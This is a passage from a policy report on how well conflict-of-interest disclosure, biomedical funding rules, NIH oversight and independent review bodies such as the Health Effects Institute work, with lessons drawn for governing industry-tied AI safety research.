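| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure did make the estimators more sceptical, since the gap between the advice and their guesses grew from about $3 to $6. But the advisers raised their figures by $4, which more than offset the extra scepticism. Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to make up for it, and that those who have given fair warning may feel entitled to do so.

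The advisers could give any figure they liked to a stranger they would never advise again. Scientists have to show some data and protect their reputations, so the effect on published research is probably smaller. It is most plausible for choices that readers can't see, such as how to score forty borderline answers.

The same three researchers later replicated the effect in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and found a partial remedy. People discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. In the malware study, this would mean publishing an independent scorer's count next to the professor's.

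### Doctors reading about drug trials

Doctors react to funding when an experiment draws their attention to it. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The summaries varied randomly in trial quality and in whether they named a drug company, the NIH or no funder.

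The doctors said they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial, according to MDedge. They were 36% less likely to prescribe it if the trial was of low rather than medium quality, so company funding had almost as large an effect as a clearly worse method. MM+M reported that the doctors were "half as willing" to prescribe after reading about industry funding, but that larger figure compares company-funded trials with NIH-funded ones.

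Both figures make the effect sound bigger than it was, because they restate odds ratios as percentages. The 32% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.68. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug when the summary named no funder, that ratio would lower the share to about 40% (0.68 / 1.68), a fall of 10 percentage points. The odds ratio for company funding against NIH funding was 0.52, which would lower the share from 50% to 34%.

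The doctors trusted company-funded trials less, whether the trials were good or bad. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should mainly determine its credibility (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog, sided with the doctors, who have a reasonable case, because company-funded trials favour the sponsor more often even after researchers account for quality.

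It is much harder to say how large the discount should be. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and a trial of a working drug succeeds 80% of the time. If an independent trial of a useless drug succeeds 5% of the time, a successful independent trial means the drug works with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If a sponsored trial of a useless drug succeeds 15% of the time, the probability is 84%. A reader should then be ten percentage points less confident in a sponsored result, but working this out requires the 15% figure, and a disclosure statement gives only the sponsor's name. Nobody has an estimate of the equivalent rate for AI safety papers.

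The internists also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. Other experiments with doctors found that disclosure had less effect. A three-arm randomised trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Naming a company as the funder didn't change how credible or relevant they found it, although their stated attitudes to the industry suggested it would. Psychiatrists who received money or sales visits from drug companies found the trial more credible than the others did. If AI researchers are similar, a disclosure will have least effect on readers who have company ties themselves.

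### Peer reviewers and editors

Peer reviewers have more influence than ordinary readers because they help decide what gets published. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over nearly four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts without knowing who the authors were. Software alternated between sending reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withholding them, so most manuscripts had some reviewers who saw the statements and some who didn't.

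Reviewers rated how desirable the manuscript was for publication on a five-point scale. Those who saw the statements gave an average of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70. When the authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Reviewers who saw the declared conflict therefore gave slightly higher scores, not lower ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26. Editors had earlier said that it would take a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision, so the trial rules out a penalty of that size.

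The reviewers were confident they could correct for a conflict they knew about. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers hardly differed from their real scores. Of 221 reviewers who had seen a statement and answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the statement had made no difference to those comments.

However, most of the declared conflicts were mild. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with a conflict reported commercial funding, while 140 reported government grants. Reviewers also rated whether the authors had significant conflicts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and manuscripts with a declared conflict averaged 2.11. The reviewers may therefore have ignored the statements because they saw little to worry about. For the 115 commercially funded manuscripts, the interval runs from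 −0.24 to 0.30, which still makes a large penalty unlikely. The study did not test how reviewers would react to an author who earns most of their income from the company whose product the paper assesses.

John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a conflict, and there is no consensus on whether they should recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another expert. The journal's editors saw every statement and rejected no manuscript because of one, though they may have used the statements in ways the trial didn't measure. The researchers suggest that editors could routinely add a methodologist or an extra reviewer when a conflict is serious. Loewenstein, who worked on both this trial and the coin experiments, told Carnegie Mellon University that people in medicine wrongly believe disclosure has dealt with the problem.

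### Discouraging the tie itself

Disclosure has worked better in experiments where people could avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could accept or refuse an incentive to give biased advice. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to refuse it, apparently because they didn't want to look biased.

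This is encouraging for small, optional ties such as a consulting fee or a sponsored trip, but less relevant to a researcher who can't study a company's model without the company's help. Disclosure also deters people only if they expect someone to think worse of them for it or to act on it. A researcher whose colleagues admire posts at leading AI companies may be glad to declare one.

Few institutions act on disclosures. An editor at ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, said it requires disclosures but never uses them to ban anyone from writing. The same editor mentioned a proposal by Barrios and co-authors that universities should discount heavily conflicted research when deciding on promotions. This would give researchers a much stronger reason to avoid ties, but also a stronger reason to hide them.

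### AI money in philosophy

Philosophers began to argue about disclosure in earnest in July 2026, after Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, and Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, published an open letter to their field's journals. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor telling *Science* that the last five years had brought "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy". The letter had more than 200 signatures by July 12, according to 许's *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (2026).

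The letter asks journals to make authors disclose any tie that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the list, which includes jobs, paid or unpaid consulting, grants, investments, free access to data or models, past affiliations and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Journals would publish the disclosures with each paper, add them to old papers, and correct or retract a paper if an author had failed to disclose.

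In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender base their case on the tobacco industry, which influenced science largely by methods that academic norms allow. One such method is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described. A social media firm might pay for work on whether content moderation violates free speech, and so draw attention away from misinformation. A reader who learns who funded one such paper still doesn't know which papers went unwritten for lack of funding.

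Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, agrees that journals should require disclosure but thinks the letter focused on the wrong problem. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Kumar, 2026), he concedes that company money can distort philosophy even though readers can check an argument for themselves, because a funded author can give weak objections plenty of space and dismiss strong ones in a sentence. But he argues that professional incentives distort the field more, and bias it against AI. He says that journals prefer papers that criticise the technology, that grants go to people who find ethical problems in it, and that academics resent what chatbots have done to student essays and may fear for their own status. In his view, a few enthusiasts with company money make the literature slightly less lopsided.

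Kumar claims that the vast majority of AI ethics is negative, but he doesn't count papers to support this. Even if he is right, he accepts that the right amount of criticism depends on how harmful AI turns out to be. The incentives he describes are real, but a disclosure form can't do much about them. Nearly every author wants to publish and win grants, so disclosing this wouldn't help readers tell papers apart. Only some authors receive a company salary, which is a good reason to disclose it even if other biases are larger.

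Kumar's point about the Mellon Foundation is harder to answer. Mellon dominates humanities funding and decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He argues that disclosing Mellon funding achieves little, because most colleagues share the foundation's outlook and won't discount the work. The internists in Kesselheim's experiment likewise distrusted company money much more than public money. Readers discount work paid for by funders they already distrust, and those funders may not be the most influential.

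Callender replied that biased work can mislead people even when it is a small minority of the research. Public and charitable money paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer. A handful of scientists, such as Fred Singer, had a huge influence on climate change denial. Industry-funded reports reached Congress, local commissions and the press. Kumar answered that he had only rejected the idea that companies were flooding the field. He said professional incentives remained the bigger problem.

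Callender's examples are a good answer to the claim that a few funded papers can't do much harm, but a weaker argument for disclosure in journals. A legislator who hears a paper's conclusion in testimony is unlikely to have read the disclosure statement at the end of the paper. The statement helps if an opponent or a journalist looks it up.

Patrick Lin signed the letter, although he said it would apply to him and he worried about the burden. He asked whether a free trip to a conference counts as a tie, and doubted he could work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. He also feared that governments or critics could misuse the information. O'Connor replied that inconvenience was no reason to let industry influence go unseen, and that typical policies cover travel. Lin pointed out that the policies at *Science* and *Nature* don't mention travel, though *Science* asks about relevant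 political and religious beliefs. He suggested that journals start with what the law or existing custom already requires.

Lin's narrower start seems sensible, because long forms take up authors' time and can also obscure the interests that matter. In the peer-review trial, government grants outnumbered commercial ones among the declared conflicts, and reviewers saw little in the statements to concern them. One consulting contract with an AI company could easily go unnoticed in a philosopher's list of forty conference trips. J.P. Loo, another commenter, proposed that each scholar keep a single register of interests and refer readers to it, which would avoid repeating the list in every paper.

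Kumar also warned that if signatories think AI is as harmful as tobacco, they will hardly be satisfied with a line in the endnotes, and some may want to ban funded authors altogether. Callender said that the letter asked only for transparency, though he personally thought cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco.

### What philosophy journals require

A representative of *The Journal of Philosophy*, commenting on O'Connor and Callender's post, promised that the editors would consider the letter before submissions reopened.

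Several other journals had disclosure rules before the letter. Under the policy in Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*, authors in *Philosophy of Science* must declare all funding from the past 36 months whose use the funder restricts, even if it didn't support the paper. Editors see this information during review but the anonymous reviewers don't, and the journal publishes it with the article. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* also tells its editors, but not its referees, about conflicts. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* goes further to protect anonymity. Under its *Publication Ethics and Policies*, authors must disclose conflicts but should name their funders only after the journal has accepted the paper.

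Withholding a paper's funding source from reviewers probably loses little, given the result at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. If editors can't see it either, nobody can order an extra review because of it.

The 36-month rule also covers charitable money, which a policy limited to companies would miss. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the London School of Economics received $5.3 million from Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, to launch a group focused mainly on the effects of transformative AI. If the gift restricts how the group may spend it, members who receive some of the money would have to declare it on their papers in *Philosophy of Science* for three years, even on papers unrelated to AI.

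### Disclosed ties and unmade decisions

Disclosure can make a biased paper easier to challenge, and it may lead some researchers to turn down ties they don't need. The experiments give little reason to expect that readers or reviewers will correct the bias on their own. Disclosure works better when it prompts a specific action, such as scoring the forty answers a second time.

In the website study, any such action would come too late. Even a complete and true disclosure statement would appear with the paper, months after the agent had visited the websites, and it still wouldn't name anyone responsible for approving the test. Readers might take the two respectable employers as a sign that two institutions had checked the test.

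A disclosure can lead to a decision if a rule assigns someone to act on it. Callender gave the example of the University of California, where researchers may accept tobacco money but doing so triggers a special review. Someone is responsible for that review, but it covers only whether to take the money. A professor could pass the review and still have nobody to ask about releasing the agent.

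## How conflict-of-interest rules in biomedicine have performed

Medical researchers have worked with company money, and under rules about it, for decades. They have also measured the problem those rules address, which is that trials are more likely to favour a drug when its maker pays for them.

### Sponsorship and trial results

The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The review drew on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

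Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64% of sponsored trials do. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found only four papers on side effects, too few to show a difference either way.

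Sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain the gap. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the standard quality checks miss.

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists many ways the reviewers suggested a sponsor could influence a trial's findings, from how it frames the question to which results it reports. The choice of comparison is probably the easiest to understand. Suppose a new arthritis drug works better than a placebo but slightly worse than the usual treatment. A company that tests it against the placebo will get a favourable result without breaking any rule. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic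 Therapies*, which examined 157 trials from three leading journals, found that company-funded trials were more often positive and more often used a placebo or no comparison at all. The choice of dose can also favour the sponsor. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes a study of trials that compared two drugs at unequal doses, in which the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose.

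Another explanation, which is innocent and hard to rule out, is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. *Randomised trials in context* cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of company-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, the figure was 85% if a company also contributed and 62% if none did. Company influence would produce that pattern, but so would companies contributing only to promising trials.

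Not every study finds a bias. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* pooled 1,110 studies and found that company-funded ones were no more likely to misrepresent their results (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). The Cochrane review found that results and conclusions matched less often in sponsored studies, but this finding was based on only six papers. A 2023 analysis of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between company involvement and the size of a treatment's effect, but only 12% of its trials had no company funding, so it could easily have missed a link.

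There is therefore stronger evidence of bias in the results than in how authors write them up. This suggests that much of the bias enters when someone chooses the comparison, dose or outcome, long before a journal asks anyone to declare an interest.

### Disclosure statements in journals

Experiments suggest that readers and reviewers often do little with complete disclosure statements, and many statements are incomplete.

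Dunn, Coiera and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* (2016), nearly 20 years after medical journals began to require disclosure. Earlier studies had found that between 43% and 69% of articles left out conflicts, but those studies were small and defined conflicts differently, so the range is only a rough guide. In one survey of researchers who had written about calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart drugs whose safety was in dispute, 63% reported a financial conflict, and those researchers were more likely to have defended the drugs. Only 2 of the 70 articles in the study had disclosed a conflict.

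Even when authors declare a tie, most readers may not see it. Many people read only the abstract on PubMed, the US government's free database of medical research. In 2017 PubMed added a space below the abstract for conflict statements, which journals can choose whether to supply. Rogus, Ross and Lurie (2024), in *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed*, found that the share of articles with a statement there rose from 9% in 2016 to 43% in 2021, including statements that the authors had no conflicts. They also checked 3,888 articles from 40 of the most cited journals. About 30% declared a financial tie somewhere in the article, but the journals had supplied PubMed with a statement for only 63% of these. The *British Medical Journal* had supplied one for all 11 of its articles that declared a tie, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 1 of 37.

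Journals achieved more when they refused to publish unregistered trials. The US government opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, where researchers can record what they plan to measure before they start. In 2005 a group of leading medical editors made registration a condition of publication. According to Dunn and colleagues, this requirement and support from other journals greatly accelerated registration, although journals still publish some trials that break the rule. Registration also directly addresses one source of the bias, because anyone can check whether the published outcomes match those the researchers planned to report.

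### Open Payments

Disclosure statements depend on authors to report their own conflicts, while Open Payments, a public US database, uses reports from drug and device makers. A 2010 law required these companies to report what they pay doctors, and the government first released the data in 2014, covering about 546,000 physicians. Editors can look up an author in the database to check a disclosure statement they doubt.

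Such checks can reveal many undisclosed conflicts. Dunn and colleagues cite a study of Danish treatment guidelines, in which 96% had at least one author with a conflict and 2% disclosed it. The problem was smaller in American and Canadian guidelines, where 11% of authors who formally declared no conflict had one. Neither result came from Open Payments, but both show why an outside record is useful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had to assemble much the same information by hand for social media research.

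The effect of publishing the payments on anyone's behaviour is much harder to establish. Dunn and colleagues thought in 2016 that registers had revealed bias, but that it was unclear whether they had reduced it. The database has no figures for the years before it began, so it can't by itself show that publicity made payments fall. A later fall could also mean that companies had fewer new drugs to promote. A fairer test would compare doctors in states that already published payments with doctors in states where publication was new.

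A doctor who accepts meals from a company and prescribes its drug may have been swayed by the meals, or may have accepted them because they already liked the drug. Following the same doctors over time would help to separate these explanations.

### The Public Health Service rule

The US Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, attaches a stronger rule to its research grants. The original version, HHS's *Objectivity in Research* of 1995, required researchers to disclose relevant financial interests to an official their own institution had designated. The official had to ensure that conflicts would be "managed, reduced, or eliminated" (Office of Research Integrity, *Code of Federal Regulations*).

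The government revised the rule in 2011, and the current text is in the eCFR, its online edition of federal regulations. Researchers must disclose payments from a company, such as consulting fees, and shares in it if the past year's payments and the value of the shares total more than $5,000. If the company isn't publicly traded, they must disclose any shares or options, whatever their value. The interests of a spouse and dependent children count too.

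The official then decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the design, conduct or reporting of the research. If it could, the official must put a management plan in place before the institution spends any of the grant. The plan might require an independent monitor, a change to the study's design, the sale of shares or the researcher's removal from the study. The institution must report the conflict and the plan to the funding agency, check that the researcher complies, and make the main details of senior researchers' conflicts public.

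If a researcher hides a conflict or breaks the plan, the institution has 120 days to review whether the work was biased. The agency can suspend the grant if the institution has handled a conflict badly. The official is responsible for deciding about the conflict and has the power to say no, but most of the penalty for a wrong decision falls on the institution.

The rule also applies when a university passes some of its grant to a partner institution. The two must agree in writing whose conflict policy applies to the partner's researchers and how quickly they must report. This settles in advance who has to act, as a contract can in the volunteer's dilemma. But a company that funds its own work and receives none of the grant doesn't have to sign such an agreement.

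The employer that holds the grant largely determines which of a joint appointee's financial interests count under the rule. The rule covers only outside interests, so it excludes salary and shares from the institution receiving the money. A professor's company salary counts if the university holds the grant, but not if the company does.

### Who checks the officials

The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits the department's agencies, has examined the system several times. It published *How Grantees Manage Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2009) before the rule was tightened. At that time, 90% of institutions let researchers decide which interests they had to report, and institutions did not routinely verify the answers, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Report focuses on researchers’ conflicts of interest*.

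A 2008 audit found that the NIH couldn't say how many conflicts of interest institutions had reported between 2004 and 2006. For 89% of the reported conflicts, institutions hadn't explained how they were managing them.

Ten years later, the paperwork had improved considerably. HHS OIG's *NIH Has Made Strides in Reviewing Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) counted 2,755 reported conflicts in 2018, on 3% of the NIH's grants. NIH staff had reviewed every one, usually within 30 days, but they asked for more information about only 76, and nobody checked the quality of the reviews. The auditors interviewed staff at three NIH institutes. A review generally took 5 to 30 minutes at two of them and several hours at the third.

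The NIH had delayed some grants while it waited for answers, but it had never taken enforcement action over missing or late information. In 43 cases, institutions had admitted breaking the rule, which meant they had to review whether the research was biased. In 25 of these, they said they had not completed the review. They said it was under way in six of the 25, and the NIH had not told its staff to follow up on any of them.

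Institutions also neglected simpler duties. In 2018, 54% of them had not posted their conflict policy online, according to *NIH must do more to safeguard research, OIG says* (Becker's Hospital Review). *HHS OIG Identifies Opportunities to Strengthen NIH Grantees’ Oversight* (Policy & Medicine) reported that more than two-thirds of grantees failed at least one requirement in a later audit of how they handled researchers' foreign interests and funding.

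The improvement between the 2008 and 2019 audits is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, but it is still fairly convincing evidence that the revised rule produced better records, because the rule created the reports that the auditors were counting. It doesn't show that research became less biased. The auditors did not assess whether the management plans were adequate or whether institutions had reported every conflict. The 3% figure seems low, since a 2003 review cited by Dunn and colleagues found that about a third of biomedical researchers at academic institutions had held a conflict. That review counted researchers rather than grants, and officials may have reasonably dismissed many of those ties, but some probably never reached an official.

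Comparing researchers just above and just below the $5,000 limit would test the rule properly. A researcher who received $5,500 from a drug company is probably much like one who received $4,500, but only the first has to disclose the payment. If the rule works, papers by researchers just above the limit should favour the company less often than papers by those just below it. For researchers who are also doctors, the payment amounts could come from Open Payments.

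### Medical school policies

Medical schools can restrict contact with companies as well as record it. Their policies may ban gifts and free meals, limit consulting and paid talks, or keep sales representatives away from staff and students.

Most medical schools and teaching hospitals have a conflict-of-interest policy, but there is little evidence about the policies' effects. Fabbri, Hone and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals*, found 22 studies, each covering a single point in time. The median estimate was that 85% of institutions had a policy. Nine studies scored how strict the policies were, and the median score was 30% of the maximum. The reviewers also looked for studies that measured the policies' effect on research or on the quality of teaching, and found none.

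*Content and strength of conflict of interest policies at Scandinavian medical schools* (Fabbri, Mulinari and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2013 study in which doctors who had trained under conflict-of-interest policies were less likely to prescribe heavily marketed antidepressants. Prescribing is a better measure than a policy's score because it reflects what doctors do. But strict hospitals may attract doctors who already distrust marketing, so the most useful comparison is between people who trained at the same hospital before and after it adopted its policy. Policies also usually combine several restrictions, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of limits on sales visits.

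Those limits may not even be well known. *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies* (Hams, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) collected responses from 1,578 people at three American medical centres. More than 90% knew that their institution had conflict policies, but only 22% knew of any restriction on sales representatives. Most people who received the survey did not respond, and they may have known even less. Respondents with company ties were more likely to think that the policies did nothing to protect patients or reduce bias in teaching, perhaps because they were defending their own interests or had seen more of how the policies worked.

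The Scandinavian study is also useful because lecturers who treat patients there nearly always work for both a university and a hospital. None of the 15 medical schools had a strict policy on sales representatives, but hospital rules or national law may fill the gap. Fabbri and colleagues recommend that universities either adopt strict rules or point staff clearly to the ones that apply, so that nobody has to search through several sets. Thirteen of the schools had policies that named someone responsible for oversight and mentioned sanctions, but the researchers did not check whether anyone had enforced them.

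### Guideline panels

Medical societies and other organisations appoint expert panels to write treatment guidelines, which many doctors follow, so companies have an interest in what the panels recommend. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared the organisations' conflict-of-interest rules with 290 guidelines posted in 2012.

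Of the 60 organisations that described their rules, 41 said that most members of a guideline panel must be free of conflicts, but 25 of those 41 had produced at least one guideline in which most members disclosed ties to medical companies. Organisations followed their other rules more consistently. Nine of the 55 that said they published members' conflicts had issued a guideline without a disclosure statement, and 3 of the 47 that banned direct company funding had issued a guideline that disclosed such funding.

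The 25 organisations may not all have broken their own rules. Some may have adopted the majority rule only after the guidelines appeared, since the survey took place at least a year later. Others may have decided that a tie to a company was not a conflict because it was irrelevant to the guideline. But few organisations were well equipped to detect a breach. Only 24 of the 60 had a standing committee to oversee the organisation's own conflicts, and only 15 had a procedure for violations.

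A rule that most panel members must be free of conflicts is also awkward to enforce. Suppose a society needs 13 experts on a rare disease, and 10 of the 15 leading specialists advise drug companies. Only five are free of conflicts, so the society must recruit less specialised members, appoint a smaller panel or break its rule. If no particular person has to make that choice, breaking the rule is the easiest option.

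Organisations with more conflict-of-interest procedures wrote guidelines that were more sceptical of patented products. Each additional procedure was associated with 9% fewer recommendations for these products and 32% more against them. These are small changes in absolute terms, because the average guideline had only about one recommendation for such products and 0.2 against. The study compared different organisations at one time, so it cannot show that the procedures caused the difference. A society careful enough to write 15 procedures may also be careful about drugs, and might have written the same guideline if it had only five procedures.

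### Bans

In 2005 the NIH banned its own scientists from consulting for industry. US health department staff already need prior approval for outside work under the ethics rules that Lexaris reproduces. A supervisor has to judge each request, perhaps from a colleague whose research the supervisor admires. A ban removes the need to make that judgement and to write and monitor a management plan.

Under the NIH's 2005 ban on industry consulting, good scientists might leave or lose touch with the companies that could develop their discoveries. Any drop in research output or retention after 2005 is hard to attribute to the ban, because the rapid growth of the NIH's budget had ended two years earlier, and scientists might have published less or left for that reason. Comparing NIH scientists with university researchers in the same fields, who could still consult, would give better evidence of the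 ban's effect.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, later proposed a narrower ban. It recommended that researchers with a significant financial interest in a product not run studies of it on people unless their participation is essential (Resnik 2010, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*). Someone then has to decide who is essential. In AI safety, this exception could easily make the rule ineffective, because a professor with a company post may be the only person at the university whom the company allows to examine its model.

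### When the university profits

All these rules are weaker when the institution has a conflict of its own. The Public Health Service rule requires a university official to judge researchers' conflicts but does not cover the university's. In the Gelsinger case, the university that reviewed the lead researcher's shares held shares in the same company. If a university's stake in a company is worth $300 million, an official who restricts a study of that company's product may cost their employer money.

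In 2011 the HHS inspector general found that no federal rule required institutions to identify, report or manage institutional conflicts of interest, according to JD Supra's *HHS OIG Recommends New Federal Regulations to Govern NIH Grantee Institutions*. The inspector general recommended that the NIH write one. The office closed this recommendation in April 2024 and marked it "Closed Unimplemented", according to the web page for HHS OIG's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees*.

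Some institutions have adopted their own policies on institutional conflicts of interest. Fabbri and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which 41 of 74 universities, medical schools and teaching hospitals had one. Guideline organisations have done much less. At least 63% of those that Campsall and colleagues studied received money from medical companies, but only 4 of the 290 guidelines disclosed anything about the organisation's own finances. Organisations with more conflict-of-interest procedures were no more likely to disclose this information.

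The US Department of Energy based its interim conflict-of-interest policy on the Public Health Service rule and added organisational conflicts of interest, according to a comparison by COGR, an association of research universities. This shows that a funder can at least include organisational conflicts in its rules. The department isn't a medical funder, so the model can also be used outside medicine.

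### What could carry over to AI

The biomedical rules differ in whether they make anyone decide anything.

| Rule | Decision that someone must make | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal disclosure statement | None | Readers judge for themselves |
| Open Payments | None | Anyone may look up a payment |
| Trial registration | Whether to publish an unregistered trial | Journal editor |
| Public Health Service rule | Whether a tie is a conflict, and on what terms the research can proceed | Official designated by the institution |
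| Medical school policies | Whether someone has broken the policy | Often a named office or person |
| Guideline panel rules | Who may join the panel | The organisation, often without a standing committee |
| 2005 NIH ban | None in individual cases | The agency decided once for all staff |

Every decision in the table is about bias or selective reporting, not danger to outsiders. However, the structure of the Public Health Service rule is useful for that problem too, because it specifies who must decide and requires the decision before any money is spent.

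The biomedical rule's main sanction is the loss of public money, which an AI laboratory funded entirely by a company doesn't have. Gnewuch and Ruas found that governments and charities fund far more AI conference papers than companies do. A rule tied to grants could therefore still cover many researchers, but it would miss those who depend most on companies.

Studies without patients may also get less scrutiny. NIH staff told the auditors that they paid particular attention to conflicts in studies with human subjects. A reviewer who takes more care when a study could injure someone taking part may approve a language model study with little scrutiny, even if releasing the model could harm more people than a small drug trial could.

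Almost any part-time salary from an AI company exceeds the $5,000 limit, so an official would have to write a plan for nearly every joint appointee. The official would soon need standard conditions, such as independent scoring of borderline results.

AI researchers will also find it harder to measure sponsorship bias. If half of independent safety tests favoured the model, a bias as large as that in the Cochrane review would raise the share to 64% for company-sponsored tests. Researchers would need about 200 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The tests would also have to be comparable. Drug trials often share outcomes such as survival or blood pressure, whereas two AI safety tests may use different models, attacks and definitions of a harmful answer.

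Of the biomedical rules, advance registration of studies would probably transfer best to AI safety research, because it doesn't depend on patients or public grants. A company can make its model look safe by trying ten attacks when a determined user would try a thousand, much as a drug company can make its product look good by testing it against a low dose of a rival drug. If conferences accepted only safety tests that researchers had registered in advance, readers could check the number of attacks and the scoring rule against the original plan. The professor in the malware study would have had to say how to count borderline answers before seeing any.

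## Review arrangements that assign the decision to someone

Advance registration would not give anyone the power to refuse the website study. Some arrangements do name a person or body that must approve a study, check its analysis or control what its researchers publish. Most of these protect the people who take part in a study or the accuracy of its results, and few were designed to address dangers to outsiders.

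### One ethics board for several institutions

A medical study at ten American hospitals could once need approval from ten ethics boards. Since January 2020, the revised Common Rule has required institutions collaborating on federally funded research to rely on a single board for the part done in the United States. The funding agency names the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. An agency can allow an exception if it records its reasons, and laws that require a second review still apply.

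The board can refuse a study, demand changes, or suspend it if participants come to unexpected harm. An institution that relies on another organization's board must sign a document dividing the responsibilities between them. The institution's officials can still keep their staff out of a study the board has approved, but they can't go ahead with one it has refused. The grant or the participating institutions cover the cost, depending on the arrangement.

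If HHS pays for the deception study and both employers are engaged in it, the employers will have agreed in writing which board reviews the volunteers' chats with the model. But that board has no authority over whether the weights are released.

Most of the evidence on single boards is about speed. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Todd Wagner and colleagues, 2010) found that cancer research sites using a central board completed their reviews about a month sooner than other sites. The central-board sites had chosen to join, so they may have been better organised to begin with.

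Nobody knows whether a single board protects participants as well as several did. The US Government Accountability Office (2023) reported in *Institutional Review Boards* that the federal agencies in charge had not assessed how effectively boards protect people. In theory, a single board misses problems that a second compulsory and independent reviewer would catch. Little may be lost if the ten boards were all reading the same protocol and trusting each other to have read it properly.

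### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has funded research on air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and companies that make vehicles and engines have each provided roughly half of its core funding. These sponsors often hope for opposite results, because evidence that exhaust fumes kill people supports stricter limits, which manufacturers must pay to meet.

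HEI has an independent board of directors and a committee of scientists that selects the projects, so neither sponsor chooses the researchers. A separate committee, which has no part in the selection, reviews each final report, and HEI publishes that committee's comments with the results. HEI can turn down a study or criticise it in print, but it can't stop a car company from paying for the same work elsewhere.

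The arrangement had its hardest test in the late 1990s. The EPA had relied heavily on two studies when it set limits on fine particles in the air, and industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard researchers had promised confidentiality to the participants in one of the studies, so they gave its data to HEI, which commissioned an outside team to check it.

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2000) published the result as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*. The Harvard study had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and the new team found 28%. The American Cancer Society study, which compared many more cities, had found a difference of 17%, and the new team found 18%.

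Vehicle makers had paid about half of HEI's core costs, yet the result of the reanalysis helped their regulator. This is good evidence that they didn't control the reanalysis, but it is only one case, and it can't show whether HEI avoids subjects that neither sponsor wants to pay for.

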